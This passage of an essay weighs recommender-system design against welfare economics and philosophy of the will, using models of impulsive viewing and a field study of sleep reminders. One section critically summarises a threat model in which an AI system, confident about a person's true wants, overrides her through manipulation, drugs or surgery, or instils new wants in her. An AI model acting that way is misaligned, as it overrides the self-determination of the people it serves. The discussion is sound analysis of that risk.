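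Gul and Pesendorfer, who devised the model of temptation and menus, go further and accept only choices as evidence. They hold that an economic theory consists of its testable implications for choice, and that evidence from psychology or brain science may inspire a theory but doesn't bear on whether it is true. If the viewer pays at noon to block the feed, they can record that she prefers an evening without it, and if she opens an unblocked feed at night, they can record that too. In their view, whether she lapsed is not a question for economics. Economists can consistently limit their subject this way, but the feed's operator can't, because he has to decide what to show her at one in the morning. If he goes by her latest choice, he is treating every click as endorsed.

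Even the choice to block something may be a poor measure of welfare. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied decisions in which the act of choosing brings feelings such as guilt, pride or anxiety. In a laboratory experiment and in surveys about important economic decisions, they found that standard choice-based methods mismeasured welfare, including methods that let people choose which options they would face. Reports of happiness and satisfaction weren't enough either. The viewer might enjoy a book more when she has turned down a feed to read it, or enjoy a clip less because a book is next to her. What she gets from an evening would then depend partly on what she passed up, and the operator couldn't infer from her decision to block the feed how much she gets from the clips.

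Designers of recommender systems seldom say which of these positions they hold. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that these systems are usually justified by a claim about welfare, namely that they estimate what users prefer and that giving people what they prefer is good for them. They also argue that most research in the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioral science and philosophy have since undermined. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which is about systems that suggest places to go, argues that two people who visit the same places may disagree about whether the enjoyment was worth the journey, and that a system that learns only from their visits inherits their biases. It proposes measuring welfare by net utility instead. This is an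 improvement because it makes the normative assumption explicit, but the assumption still needs to be defended.

### Whether reflection has authority

Most of the methods for labeling clicks give priority to what a person wants on reflection. Frankfurt's account of the will seems to support this, but Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just one more desire. If each desire gets its authority from a higher one, the result is an endless regress. The viewer wants not to be moved by her urge to watch, but she may also wish she were less strict with herself, which is a desire about that desire, and she may have mixed feelings about the wish.

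Frankfurt had anticipated this, and replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Watson thought this was arbitrary. If she can end the series that way, she could have done so at the start by committing herself to her desire for the next clip, and appealing to higher-order desires would have achieved nothing.

Bernheim and Rangel face much the same problem with choices. Suppose we let the viewer decide whether the choice she makes the day before or the one she makes at night should count. She has to decide this in advance, so her decision is hardly neutral evidence about whether choices made in advance are better. We could ask her to choose between that decision and her choice at night, but then we would need a reason to respect the new choice, and so on.

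Watson himself proposed looking at what a person values instead of at the level of her desires. The viewer's plan to sleep counts as endorsed because she judges that sleeping would be better, while the urge to watch is only an urge. This ends the regress, since a judgment about what is good isn't one more desire in the series. It also makes the label depend on her judgment, which may be bad.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses a case of this from *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, though he sincerely believes this is wrong because he was brought up to think of it as stealing. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways give him the chance, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he concludes that he is weak and wicked. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself and is responding to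 that, although he doesn't recognize it as a reason.

An observer who relied on Huck's considered judgment would label the lie a lapse. Arpaly's reading suggests that the lie expressed what he cared about better than his judgment did. A defender of reflection could answer that Huck hadn't reflected enough, and that with a better upbringing he would have endorsed what he did. That is probably true, but we can't say which upbringing would have been better unless we already know that slavery is wrong, so we are correcting his reflection by our own standard. Later in the novel, Huck decides to help Jim whatever happens to him and says, "All right, then, I'll *go* to hell." By then he wants his loyalty to move him but still thinks it is wrong. On Frankfurt's view he is now acting on an endorsed want, while on Watson's he is still acting against his values.

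Huck's case is about morality, but the same problem can arise when an operator asks whether a clip is good for someone. Suppose a law student has six months until her final exam and decides to watch nothing, see nobody and study until midnight every day until then. One evening she gives in and watches an hour of comedy, and she sleeps better than she has for weeks. The next morning she is ashamed and renews the plan. She isn't mistaken about any of the facts. She knows she would pass just as easily with an hour of comedy every night, but she feels she hasn't earned it yet.

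Watching the comedy went against what she wants on reflection, so by the usual definition it was a lapse. Someone who cares about her might still be glad that she watched it. By *Nudge*'s standard, it was a mistake, because with complete self-control she would have kept to her plan. Bernheim and Rangel would say only that her choices conflict. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* treats deference to people's choices as a presumption that we can give up if the ends they choose make their lives go worse, and says that the real problem may be the philosophical question of what a good life is. On that view, watching the comedy might have been a better decision than keeping to her plan.

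Where the plan came from might also matter. *Recommended Selves* argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. Suppose the student got her ideas about earning rest from a year of productivity videos, which the feed recommended because she kept watching them. One observer might say this makes the plan less her own. Another might reply that everyone gets their values from somewhere, and that a feed is no worse a source than a strict parent. They could both see her whole viewing history and still disagree.

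## When steering on the labels is justified

An operator who labels a user's late clips as lapses relies on a norm she might reject, but he still has to decide what to show her tonight. *Steering* her means changing what she sees or can choose so that she acts differently. The bluntest way for a feed to do this is to cut her sessions short. Users A and B have identical session lengths but very different wants, so we can work out from them what happens when the operator gets the label wrong.

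### A limit of two items

Kleinberg and colleagues don't consider such a limit, but its effects follow from their model. Net of the value of her time, an item a user wants is worth 5 to her, and an item she watches only on impulse is worth −1. Suppose the operator ends every session after two items. Both users watch the first item and each gain 5. User A wants the second with probability 0.9, which adds 4.5 on average, and watches it without wanting it with probability 0.1 × 0.5, which subtracts 0.05. Her utility falls from 49 to 9.45. For User B, the sum is 5 + 2.5 − 0.45, so her utility rises from 1 to 7.05.

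The limit makes User A worse off by 39.55 and User B better off by 6.05. If the operator weights them equally, the limit has a positive expected effect only if the chance that the user is a User B is more than 39.55 / (39.55 + 6.05), or about 87 percent. He can't get that probability from session lengths, which look the same for both users. The equal weights are also a normative assumption. Someone who thought User B's gains should count three times as much, because she gets so little from the feed, would set the threshold at only about 69 percent.

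Nearly all of User A's loss comes from items she wanted and couldn't watch. Suppose instead that the feed pauses after the second item and only the reflective self can restart it. User A restarts it in 81 percent of her sessions and User B in 25 percent of hers.

| Rule | User A's utility | User B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49 | 1 |
| Session ends after two items | 9.45 | 7.05 |
| Pause that the reflective self can lift for free | 49.14 | 7.30 |
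| The same pause, if lifting it is a nuisance worth 0.5 | 48.74 | 7.18 |

A pause that causes no nuisance makes both users better off, so the operator doesn't need to know which one he is facing. If the pause causes a nuisance equal to half the value of the time an item takes, it is worth adding when the chance of facing a User B is more than about 4 percent.

Real pauses don't work this well, because users can also tap "continue" on impulse. If they do so half the times they feel the impulse, the benefits of the free pause fall by half, and if they always do, User B is back at 1. The operator could make restarting slower to hold off the impulse, but a nuisance greater than about 0.17 leaves User A worse off than with no pause.

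These calculations also count only the reflective self's utility. If an item watched on impulse is worth as much as any other, User B loses 31.5 per session from the free pause instead of gaining 6.3. So even the free pause has a positive expected benefit only if the operator is more than five-sixths sure that the clips it prevents are lapses.

### No feed is neutral

An operator who doubts the labels still can't leave users alone, because every feed setting influences what they watch. Some video has to come first, and the next one either starts by itself or doesn't. Putting the newest posts first favors people who post often, and a random order favors whatever kind of content is most plentiful. An operator who ranks by watch time because he doesn't want to judge anyone's clicks is treating all of them as endorsed. That decision leaves User B worse off, just as the two-item limit does to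 User A.

Platforms already use labels of a sort. *Recommended Selves* reproduces a simplified formula for how a social media feed scores a post. The formula adds 10 times the chance that the user will share the post, smaller multiples of the chances of a like or a comment, and 4 times the expected viewing time. It subtracts 10 times the chance that the post is clickbait and 7 times the chance that it is low-quality news. Whoever chose the two negative weights decided that some clicks are poor evidence of what people want, or that some wants shouldn't decide what people see.

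This is a good reply to an operator who says he only gives people what they click on. But it doesn't establish which labels he should use, and not all forms of influence are equal. Moving a clip from first place to fifth leaves a user more choice than shutting down the feed, because she can still scroll to the clip. The operator may also be able to ask her what she would like, which he couldn't do if ranking and guessing were the same thing.

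### Error, paternalism and profit

The two-item limit illustrates the risk of error. A rule that helps most users can easily do more harm than good if the feed is only mildly bad for them and very good for everyone else.

The objection from paternalism applies even when the operator is right that the user is lapsing. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, adopts a definition on which a government intervention is paternalistic if it aims to correct a person's failure of judgment and promote her own good. An operator who pauses a feed because he thinks the user is lapsing has the same aim. She might agree that watching the last nine clips wasted her time and still think the decision was hers to make.

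The operator also has a conflict of interest. A company that sells advertising earns more from long sessions, so it has a reason to call a click endorsed whenever the evidence is unclear, and the evidence is nearly always unclear. Labeling clicks as lapses may be no safer, because a model that predicts when a user's resolve is weakest also predicts when she is easiest to sell to. *Recommended Selves* describes a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". A company could use that information to protect these users or to decide when to show them an ad.

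### People's own judgment

Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves", is meant to limit paternalism by letting people set the goal. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which may provide a better route than the driver would find but lets her choose the destination. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, and he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. In another, Joan, a student who wants to drink less, does so after learning that most students at her university drink very little. Both wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards. A user who has asked for help getting to sleep by midnight is in much the same position.

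The standard is less helpful when people's judgments depend on the steering. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose health insurer enrolls her by default in a cheap plan with limited coverage, and she prefers that plan. If she had started with an expensive plan that covers more, she would have preferred that one. She would judge herself better off either way. Sunstein accepts that he can't choose between the plans by this standard, and he suggests looking at her welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. The standard still excludes any plan she would dislike. Many users of a feed may be like Mary, content with documentaries or with clips depending on which they had got used to.

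Sugden objects that *Nudge* switches between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes the phrase means what people would choose if they made no errors, and then an expert can make the judgment for them. For example, Thaler and Sunstein argue that overweight Americans' diets can't be best for them and infer that there must be a mistake somewhere, without identifying particular mistakes these people make about food. An operator reasons the same way if he sees a three-hour session, decides that nobody could want that, and concludes that the user lapsed.

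At other times the phrase refers to what people themselves acknowledge. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, who could have followed it into the kitchen but thanked him. Sugden agrees that they wanted him to take it but doubts that such cases are common. He imagines Jane, who knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cream cake anyway. She might say that she can't resist it, or that she has resolved not to eat cake often but doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. If she gives the second answer calmly, away from the cake, eating it isn't contrary to her own judgment. A user who sets a bedtime and cheerfully ignores it may feel the same way.

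Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, points out that the question covered problems of any size in any part of life. The question also began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather count how many people use tools that openly restrain them, such as the "panic buttons" that let online gamblers lock their own accounts for a fixed period. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one for every 900 users.

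That seemingly low rate is hard to interpret because many gamblers have no problem to solve, and naive ones don't expect to need the button. A firm may also have little reason to make such a button easy to find, since the news report Sugden cites was about the firm's complaint that the button was hurting its profits.

### Protecting opportunity

In other work, Sugden has defended a different standard, based on people's interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. Applying it doesn't require finding out what people really prefer. An operator who followed it would try to widen users' opportunities rather than correct their choices. He would reject the two-item limit because it takes the third item away from both users. He could offer more ways to search and filter, and let each user decide how to spend their time at one in the morning.

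One advantage of this approach is that the operator needs no labels. Another is that it respects a person's right to stay up late, even if she made other plans at breakfast.

User B is a hard case for it. She has more opportunities with an endless feed than with a two-item limit, but her reflective self rates her 6.05 worse off per session. Replying that the reflective self doesn't represent all of her would require a norm about which self counts, just as the label did.

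The standard also gives little guidance about ranking. Suppose two feeds contain the same million videos, but one puts lectures first and the other puts clips first. A simple count of opportunities can't distinguish them, even though most people will watch something near the top. If a video on page 400 doesn't count as a real opportunity, we need to decide which videos deserve the few places near the top. Self-restraint causes a similar difficulty. A button that locks the feed until morning gives the user an extra option during the day, but pressing it takes away her options that night.

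### A confident system would take control

An operator who doubts his labels has a reason not to steer on them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that is confident in how it has divided a person's behavior into wants and errors. The system can either leave her alone or replace her policy with one that perfectly maximizes a reward function it chooses. Manipulative advertising is a mild version of this, and extreme versions might involve drugs or coercive brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann define an action as *overriding* a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behavior earns much less reward than it could under that function.

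If the person isn't perfectly rational, the system always gains by taking over, because it can at least make her pursue the same wants without errors. In the two-self model, a User B who never lapsed would have a utility of 10 instead of 1, so a system that was sure of the model would suppress her impulsive self if it could. It would do the same to User A to raise her utility from 49 to 50. Other researchers had argued that a robot that serves people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey people when they are irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument.

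A perfectly rational person isn't safe either. Suppose she can get a value of at most 10 from satisfying her wants, and she already does. The system could instill a new want that is very easy to satisfy. Satisfying it would earn 100, and the value she gets from her old wants would fall only to 9.9. If the system assigns only a 1 percent chance that the new want counts as truly hers, the expected value of instilling it is still 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.9, or about 10.8. That is more than 10, so the system instills it.

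Under this definition, leaving a person alone can also count as overriding her if she does badly on her own. Armstrong and Mindermann note that there is "no natural zero or default", which is the extreme form of the argument that no feed is neutral. If inaction has no special status and only the reward function matters, only cost and doubt keep the system from moving from a pause button to brain surgery.

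They acknowledge in a footnote that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which they call the main problem. Trying to repair it by subtracting some reward whenever the system takes over would require another normative assumption, because her behavior doesn't determine how much to subtract. Even with better labels, an operator with an ordinary feed still needs limits on what he may do with them.

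### Labels that seem to confirm themselves

If an operator steers people using wrong labels, their later clicks may not correct the mistake, because people can click only on what the feed offers them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which an algorithm learns from people's behavior, and what it learns determines what they see and therefore what they do next. Small early differences can grow large in such a loop. In the MusicLab experiment, which the paper discusses, people saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, largely because of early luck, and the songs' quality predicted their popularity poorly.

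Suppose a user picks the first of two videos on her screen 80 percent of the time, whatever the videos are. One operator believes that she endorses documentaries and that clips are her lapses. He puts a documentary first, and she chooses it 80 percent of the time. His colleague believes the opposite, puts a clip first, and sees her choose it just as often. Each could run the feed for years without seeing anything to make him doubt his label. They could discover the effect of position by randomizing the order, but they would still disagree about which of her choices were lapses.

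Steering can also change the person. In a case from *Recommended Selves*, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be acting like one and starts to see less of her conservative relatives, but the recommendations may actually be based on her neighborhood. Similarly, an operator who tells a user that she often watches longer than she wants to could lead her to feel guilty about evenings she used to enjoy, and then to report them as lapses in the operator's next survey.

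Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large attempt to discourage late-night viewing. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record videos urging viewers to go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. It stopped doing so for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers followed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second.

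Late-night use *rose* by 14.75 percent in the group with the higher scores, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher than in the other group. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on time spent watching live streams, which the ranking change didn't apply to.

Luo and colleagues think the recommendation system learned from how people responded to the reminders. The reminders featured celebrities, and some users liked that sort of entertainment more than the system had estimated. After the campaign, the share of gaming videos in these users' feeds rose by about 4 percent, and the share of videos about books fell by more than 2 percent. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. The share of celebrity videos rose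 by less than 1 percent, which is surprising if celebrities were the attraction. The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for the celebrities or made people feel closer to the platform. The researchers give evidence against these explanations but can't rule them out.

The platform presented the campaign as a way to reduce unhealthy use, but Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as evidence of "latent demand" that the old feed had failed to meet. The extra minutes could reflect either, since some users may have stayed up because they had found videos they loved, and others because the feed had become harder to stop watching. An operator who already believed that users endorsed their late viewing could cite the increase as proof, even though his own campaign had caused it. Luo and colleagues leave open how the campaign affected users' welfare. They also suggest that platforms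 could use such campaigns to discover hidden preferences, and admit that this conflicts with the original purpose.

The platform could detect the effect only because most users didn't get the higher scores. If it had steered everyone at once, it would have had no one to compare them with and might have blamed the increase on a holiday.

### Four possible licenses

An operator might justify steering a user on the grounds that she chose the rule, can see and undo it, benefits from it under most plausible labelings, or approves of it afterwards. Each of these justifications has some force but can fail.

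**The user chose the rule.** Suppose the operator offers the two-item limit instead of imposing it. If both users foresee their lapses, User B accepts, because 7.05 is more than 1, and User A declines. The operator no longer needs to meet the 87 percent probability threshold or label any clicks. This is probably the best of the four justifications.

But a naive User B would reject the limit. She expects no lapses, so she predicts a utility of 10 without the limit and 7.5 with it. Choices also depend on how someone presents the options. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. The designer of a setup screen can influence someone choosing a limit in a similar way.

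A majority can't choose the rule for everyone else either. Sunstein cites surveys in several countries in which most people approve of nudges toward healthy living, but they may have been thinking of other people. *Better off as judged by themselves*, a separate paper on whether people support nudges to change their own behavior, cites a review that found support for health measures was highest among people who didn't engage in the targeted behavior. A platform that polled its users about late-night limits might likewise find most of the support among those who don't use it late at night.

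**She can see it and undo it.** *From nudging to budging* describes Thaler and Sunstein's approach as liberty-preserving, meaning that it should not burden people who want to choose differently. The free pause meets this condition, and User A would hardly notice it. But a pause that doesn't burden User A may not burden User B's impulsive self either. To stop the impulse, an operator has to make the pause somewhat annoying, which burdens everyone who wants to continue.

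A user who never lifts the pause hasn't necessarily agreed to it. Sunstein's George never bothered to switch from coal power to wind, and when his government enrolled him in wind power, he didn't bother to switch back. He says he likes the new arrangement, but he was content with the old one too. *Recommended Selves* reports that many users see no value in the controls feeds already offer. In the Chinese campaign, viewers could scroll past the reminder in a second, but they couldn't see what the system had learned from their reaction, and they had no button to undo it.

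**Steering helps under most plausible labelings.** If so, the operator can act without deciding which labeling is correct, but he still has to give some labelings more weight than others, and those weights depend on his norms. He can't just count labelings, because for every one that makes a given click a lapse, another fits the record equally well and makes it endorsed. Removing that clip therefore helps under half of them and harms under the other half. Someone who thinks there is even a 20 percent chance that impulsive viewing is worth as much as any other viewing should reject the free pause.

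Some measures do well under nearly any weighting. Correcting a misleading title or showing a clock on the screen does very little harm if users endorse every click, and may prevent some mistakes if they don't. But measures this safe may do little for the people who most need help, such as User B, who already knows what time it is.

**She approves afterwards.** Approval after the fact is the easiest of the four for an operator to manufacture, though it lets the user judge the result from experience. Mary approves of whichever insurance plan she gets. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero has come to love Big Brother. A less sinister problem is that users who hate a new feed may leave, so a survey six months later reaches mostly those who like it.

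Approval can also be temporary. Sugden points out that Thomas might agree to the operation, then read a website that stresses its risks shortly before surgery and wish he had refused. User B may likewise thank the operator at breakfast for the pause, but resent it at one in the morning.

Approval can have some value even when the steering caused it. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, used to talk on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings made him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings changed his mind by making a real danger clear to him, so he could still approve of the change after learning exactly how it came about. A user who approves of her new feed only because she has forgotten what else there was to watch might stop approving if she learned that this was the reason.

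An operator can partly check whether the pause itself produced users' approval of it by withholding it from a random group and asking both groups which version they prefer. If users without the pause want it and users with it want to keep it, the pause can't have produced all of the approval. If each group prefers what it already has, the result is mostly evidence that people prefer what they are used to.
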